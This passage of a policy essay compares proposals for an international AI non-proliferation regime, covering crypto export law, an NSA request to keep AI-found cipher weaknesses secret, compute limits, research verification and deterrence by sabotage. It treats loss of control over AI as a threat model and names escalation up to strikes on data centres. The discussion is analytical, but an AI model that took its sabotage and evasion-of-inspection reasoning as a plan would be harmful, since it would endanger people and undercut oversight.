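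A panel of appeal judges agreed with her in May 1999, by two votes to one. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the old controls. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code. That ruling still stands, but it did not settle how far the government may regulate code for reasons of national security.

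These cases protect a company's insight best when it appears in a paper or in readable code, so a rule requiring a licence to publish either would face a serious legal challenge. It is less clear whether they protect model weights, because nobody can learn an idea by reading a file of a trillion numbers. The cases also give customers no obvious right to a model that will help break ciphers. A limit on what commercial models may do is therefore easier to defend in court than a limit on what their developers may write, and it is probably more useful, since it applies to every user regardless of nationality.

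### Asking, paying, licensing and forbidding

No general American law lets the NSA order a private company to stop doing mathematics. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) describes the request as a directive but adds that its legal basis is unclear. The agency can still ask, however, and a company may agree. Asking is fast and avoids a public argument that could reveal the secret, but outsiders can't tell how freely the company agreed. VandeHei says that the administration has privately rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He approves of the arrangement, though he calls it something like "a secret regulatory regime". After the sudden order against Anthropic's models in June, no AI company could assume that refusing an official request would have no consequences. A court can strike down a request that is really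 a threat, but only if somebody sues, and companies that have agreed to keep quiet seldom sue.

The government has firmer legal control over research it pays for. Officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. They can't simply classify a company's independent discovery, but they can hire the company to do the work under a classified contract, with cleared staff and an agreed right to review publications. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a review agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, although the government did not claim that his book contained secrets. The NSA reportedly wants a small team working closely with it, and a classified contract would provide most of that. It would not bind anyone who declined the money. In 1980 the NSA offered to fund part of Adleman's research in place of the National Science Foundation.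 He refused because he feared that the agency would classify his results, and the foundation eventually paid. AI companies with billions in revenue need NSA funding even less than he did.

Licensing and bans would also bind researchers who would not comply voluntarily. For publications, both would face legal obstacles from the Pentagon Papers and Bernstein cases, and the only close model is the born-secret rule. A temporary ban on disclosing one specific, unrepaired weakness might survive a court challenge, because the danger is concrete and ends once the weakness is fixed. A standing ban on a field of research would be much harder to justify. Some proposals for an international AI agreement would still ban certain kinds of AI research.

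### When a rival finds the same result

American law does not bind researchers in Beijing or Paris. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Geo News, thinks the NSA's effort will fail for this reason: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

The history of cryptography partly supports him. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, worked out what was essentially RSA in 1973, and the MIT group found it independently four years later. But some secrets have lasted much longer. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered a powerful general attack on ciphers, which the NSA already knew. IBM kept quiet at the agency's request, and academics did not publish the method until around 1990. Few people outside government were looking for it in the 1970s. AI increases the number of capable searchers, and Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately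 within months of each other, so a similar secret now looks very unlikely to last 16 years.

Even a short silence can help. Suppose that defenders need *D* months to replace a weak system and a rival needs *R* months to find the weakness alone. If the discoverer publishes an attack at once, users are exposed for *D* months. If it stays silent while defenders work, they are exposed for

$$\max(0,\ D - R).$$

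Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, about seven months after their statement. If a Chinese laboratory needed three months to find the same weaknesses, keeping them secret would cut the companies' exposure from seven months to four. Most organisations will take longer to move than these two companies, so they would be exposed for longer. Secrecy also does not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded and can decrypt later.

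The government announced on 2 December that there was a problem so that defenders would know to hurry. The announcement also revealed to rivals that AI can find such weaknesses. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov took a similar hint in 1942, when he noticed that journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission.

The formula does not justify a pause in research. Whether a pause helps depends on how a rival would get the result. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei, and a pause does protect against that, since nobody can steal a discovery that has not been made. But if the rival is searching independently, the pause gives it time to find a weakness first, and defenders then get no warning. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only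 90 days behind. The fear of theft is reasonable, but better security at the companies would address it without stopping the search for weaknesses.

Withholding a cheaper way to train dangerous models would be harder to justify by the same reasoning. Secrecy about a weak cipher can end once people have installed a replacement, but no patch can stop a training method from working, so secrecy could only delay its spread.

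## Proposals for a full non-proliferation regime

Chip controls, secrecy and pressure on allies developed as separate policies. Since 2024, several authors have proposed combining them into one regime that could keep anyone from building unsafe AI. They disagree about who should run it and, most of all, whether it should bind the United States.

### Five designs

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build and keep a large lead in AI. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence, AI far smarter than any human, would give its owner a military advantage like that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He says America should then "use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". In another chapter, *IV. The Project*, he expects the leading laboratories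 to merge under government control and democracies to form a coalition. So far, politics has moved in the opposite direction. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a club of countries that would regulate their own AI, share the benefits, and deny chips and cloud computing to non-members. He expects the United States and its democratic allies to form the core, because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. He would admit most other states that accept the rules.

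Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence between great powers, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that tries to dominate others through AI, or risks losing control of an AI system, should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They think this deterrence already exists and want to make it stable. For this, governments would agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and promise not to fortify them.

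Belfield proposes combining four institutions. National regulators would examine the largest training runs, an international agency would check the regulators, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. The United States, its allies and private companies could also carry out the largest runs in a joint project.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes the strictest regime, a worldwide halt led by the United States and China that might last decades. Existing models could keep running, but nobody could use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train a new one, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3.

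| Design | What it restricts | Who decides what is unsafe | What binds the United States | Offer to outsiders | Response to violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Rivals' access to American secrets, weights and chips | The US government | Its own judgement | Help with peaceful uses | Pressure backed by American military power |
| O'Keefe | Frontier models with dangerous abilities | Members, through common standards | Its own laws, inspections and peer review | Membership, with a share of the benefits | Expulsion and loss of chips and software |
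| Hendrycks and colleagues | Bids for dominance; rogue actors' access to chips and weights | Each great power | Fear of sabotage | Cooperation against terrorists | Sabotage, or denial for rogue actors |
| Belfield | Large training runs | National regulators, checked by an agency | Its own regulator and the agency | Chips in return for certified regulation | No advanced chips |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | The same limits as everyone else | Supervised use of chips for states that join | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes |

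### Testing models or counting operations

O'Keefe's design comes closest to regulating danger directly. Evaluators would test a frontier model for specific dangerous abilities before its release, and national policy would govern any model that had none. But tests just before release, like the controls of June 2026, apply only after the model has been built.

Belfield and Scher and colleagues at MIRI both propose limits on training computation, which a regulator can check before training starts. Belfield would apply extra scrutiny from 10<sup>26</sup> operations and expects to raise that threshold over time. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve smaller runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. They would prefer to set limits by capability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to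 do before training it.

Small groups of chips would escape monitoring. Under the MIRI agreement, anyone could keep up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a declared facility. At half of its top 8-bit speed, an H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so reaching the ban on that hardware would take

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^7 \text{ seconds} \approx 2 \text{ years.}$$

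That is slow enough to discourage most people, as long as algorithms don't improve. If efficiency improved threefold a year, then in two years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about 80 days. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, they would need a week. Scher and colleagues conclude that a lasting halt must also stop research that improves algorithms. They dislike the idea, but if that research continued, the authorities would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers.

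The ban would cover better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for spreading training over many small sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Someone would have to decide whether the ban applies to each new method, and many methods help both general-purpose and narrow systems.

### How to police research

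Research is harder to monitor than the chips in a data centre, which a government can count. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) collects 28 measures that might give one country confidence that another is obeying a research ban. Eight target secret projects, 12 target organisations that have declared themselves, five target declared chips, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

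Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. He suggests rewards like those of the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants might also need asylum for their families. International inspectors could search suspicious sites at short notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, although no country has used that provision.

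To protect trade secrets, an AI system could read all of a declared company's code and report to inspectors only whether it had found a violation. The system would have to resist attempts to trick it, and inspectors would need proof that the company had shown it everything. Other measures include resident auditors, monitoring software on researchers' computers, and advance registration of research plans.

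One of the more promising ideas is to check training runs for undeclared methods. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large data centre to get the full benefit. If inspectors approved only known methods there, the team could not use its discovery at scale without revealing it.

Some discoveries need little equipment, which is a problem for a ban on research. Scher cites an earlier study by Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, which looked at the new techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. About half of them took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. People could therefore do much of the research that the MIRI agreement bans on hardware that it lets them keep at home. A discovery may also be short enough to memorise.

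Other facts make the task easier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so serious developers eventually need more chips. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Most would stop if the work became a crime, and investors would leave too. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress fell in proportion, a year's worth of improvement would take 10 to 100 years. He calls the guess speculative, and it assumes that people still do most of the research, which is becoming less true.

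A secret project with a capable research model would need chips but few scientists, so inspectors would have fewer people to interview and fewer potential informants. Scher calls hidden data centres the hardest problem for this reason. However, inspectors would face fewer legal and moral objections to watching everything a model does than to watching a person. Scher also warns that governments could use his measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

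MIRI designed its agreement for the models of mid-2025. It thought these models could not do much to advance research by themselves, so the agreement concentrates on new training. MIRI acknowledged that once models became more capable, a halt would also require monitoring how people use existing ones. According to METR, AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic considerably in late 2026, so a halt agreed now would probably need this more intrusive monitoring from the start.

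### A training run outside the regime

Suppose satellite images reveal a large data centre in a country that has joined no non-proliferation agreement. A defector reports that engineers there are training a frontier model, that nobody has tested it for dangerous abilities, and that a competent thief could copy its weights.

Aschenbrenner gives no procedure for this case, but under his proposal Washington would presumably offer the country help with peaceful uses of AI if it stopped and threaten it if it did not. O'Keefe's club would trace the supplier of the chips, cut off replacements and cloud access, and offer the country membership if it adopted the safety standards. Belfield's design would do much the same, and its registry of numbered chips would make the supplier easier to find. If the country already had enough chips to finish the run, neither O'Keefe's design nor Belfield's would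 stop it in time.

To deal with pariah states, Hendrycks and colleagues want chips that disable themselves after crossing a forbidden border. A great power would instead face demands for inspection, then spying, corrupted training data, open cyberattacks on its data centers' cooling or electricity and, as a last resort, missiles. But these measures are meant for projects that threaten dominance or loss of control, and a poorly secured model might threaten neither. A middle-sized country with no hostile intentions doesn't fit either category well.

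Under the MIRI agreement, any unauthorised training run above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its safeguards. Members would normally start with sanctions and visa bans, but could go on to sabotage the data centre, seize its chips or bomb it. A member that attacked would have to announce its target and the conditions for stopping. It could attack without a prior vote, because the governing council would review the attack only afterwards.

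If the same data centre were in Texas, nobody outside the US government could object effectively under Aschenbrenner's design. Under O'Keefe's, inspectors could report the violation, but the club could hardly expel the country that designs most of its chips. Under mutual deterrence, China might sabotage the project. Under the MIRI agreement, the training run would be illegal, and even a much smaller one would need a Chinese inspector's written approval.

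### Restraining the leader

The Texas example supports the complaint that a US-led regime would restrain everyone except the United States. Aschenbrenner answers that democracies can correct their mistakes, whereas a dictator with superintelligence might stay in power permanently. That is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but it does not show that an American government in a hurry would stop its own dangerous project.

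O'Keefe wants procedures that check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", and he worries that governments will be lenient towards their national champions or towards AI that they develop themselves. A joint project would give allies more influence. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that such a project would constrain any one country's power more than an American government project would, and might secure a larger lead by combining resources. The allies would still need a real vote, since working on the project would not by itself give them much power to block decisions.

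Even the MIRI agreement would let its two leaders, the United States and China, block surprise inspections on their own territory, because every council member must consent to each one. Each country would still use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other. This arrangement is probably necessary to get either to sign, but it means that smaller countries would accept inspections that the two leaders could refuse.

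### Provoking a race or an attack

Aschenbrenner's case for winning could also persuade China to attack first. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance that an American project will succeed at *p*, the loss they would then suffer at *L*, and the cost of sabotaging it, including retaliation, at *c*. They have reason to act if

$$p \times L > c.$$

If they think the loss would be 20 times the cost of sabotage, a chance of more than 5% is enough to justify sabotage. Aschenbrenner describes the loss as almost unlimited, because the lead could be decisive enough to disarm a nuclear power.

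He replies that once China's leaders understand what is at stake, China will race anyway by building more power stations and stealing American algorithms. Even if he is right, this answers only the objection that denial starts a race, and an American project would still be exposed to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites could easily spot it and that burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long.

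Secrecy makes this worse, because a rival that might leave a data centre alone if it could see what the centre was doing has to guess instead. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose trying to make laboratories fully secure against a superpower's spies, which they think would also drive away the Chinese researchers on whom American companies depend. They suggest that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether a project was dangerous.

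Deterrence through the threat of sabotage is difficult because AI research advances gradually. A missile launch is unmistakable, but two governments could easily disagree about when an AI project has gone too far. Sabotage might also fail or only delay the project, since a developer with backups can start again. Fear of sabotage may still be better than an open race, but it leaves frightened officials with incomplete intelligence to decide whether to sabotage a project.

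### Getting rivals to join

China has little reason to join a regime designed to keep it behind, and the Chinese government describes American chip controls as a pretext for holding back its development. Aschenbrenner accepts this, and his plan does not require China to join. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because any government worried enough to sign one would also see how much it could gain by breaking it.

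O'Keefe leaves open whether China would be a member. He admits that his club would be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside. Scher and colleagues address this problem by making China a founder with a veto. They estimate that an American halt alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years. Their plan would require a large concession from the United States, which would give up its lead, and they acknowledge that neither government is willing to agree yet.

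Smaller countries need a different offer. O'Keefe proposes a bargain like that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries that comply receive cheap access to models, computing time, training for local experts or cash. He warns that a member could take chips and weights and then leave the club. Access over a network is safer for the club because the club can cut it off, though the recipient may resent that dependence. Forethought recommends that a coalition of democracies give major benefits and credible reassurance to countries outside it, which could also reduce their incentive to build rival systems.

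### Using the lead for safety

Only some of the designs require the leader to use its lead for safety work. Aschenbrenner imagines a six-month delay at a critical moment. With a two-year lead, the United States would still be 18 months ahead, but with a two-month lead it would end up four months behind. Estimates from late 2026 put China roughly three to nine months behind, so such a pause could use up most or all of the lead. An American president would have to choose to pause just when the goal looked closest.

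Before the first nuclear test, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues, who recount this exchange, fear that leaders in an AI race might accept a risk above 10% if they thought the alternative was losing.

O'Keefe and Belfield would make safety a legal condition of developing or releasing a frontier model, which is a stronger safeguard than good intentions. It would still depend on regulators resisting the argument that delay helps China. The MIRI agreement would leave the US without a lead that it could use to make time for safety work.

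### Selling American AI widely

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, places control at one end of a range of strategies and notes that someone can support controls on chips but oppose them on software. The policy of selling American chips, cloud services and models to as many countries as possible is towards the other end, and the Trump administration's export programme partly adopts it.

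The best safety argument for this policy is that a refused customer still pursues AI. It may buy from Huawei, download a Chinese open-weight model or start a national project, and Washington then knows less about what it is doing. A customer of American AI services uses models with American safeguards. In the earlier example, the untested model might have been running in a rented data centre whose owner could have stopped it.

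That argument works for services but much less well for chips sold outright. It also assumes that American companies would check what their customers do and turn away the dangerous ones, even though they earn money from those customers. The law could require sellers to do both, which would make the policy rather like O'Keefe's club.

### Resilience instead of denial

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming it leads to superintelligence.

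Their position is stronger because denial gains so little time. Repairing software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and preparing hospitals for epidemics would help whether the danger came from the Chinese government, a terrorist group or a careless company in California. These measures don't require an agreement with China, and they give nobody a reason to bomb a data centre. They would also limit what the thieves in the example could do with the stolen weights.

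Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks may be far cheaper than any defence, and suggest biological weapons as a possible case. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have better tools until hospitals, power companies and governments catch up. Denial can shorten that period, so denial and defence work well together against misuse.

The MIRI agreement and resilience conflict more over loss of control. If superintelligence is close and could defeat any defence, preparing to absorb its effects is no substitute for preventing it. If institutions can keep adapting to AI, a worldwide ban on research, enforced by inspectors and air strikes, would do great harm for little benefit. The choice between them therefore depends mainly on which forecast about AI is right, and the evidence so far is inconclusive.
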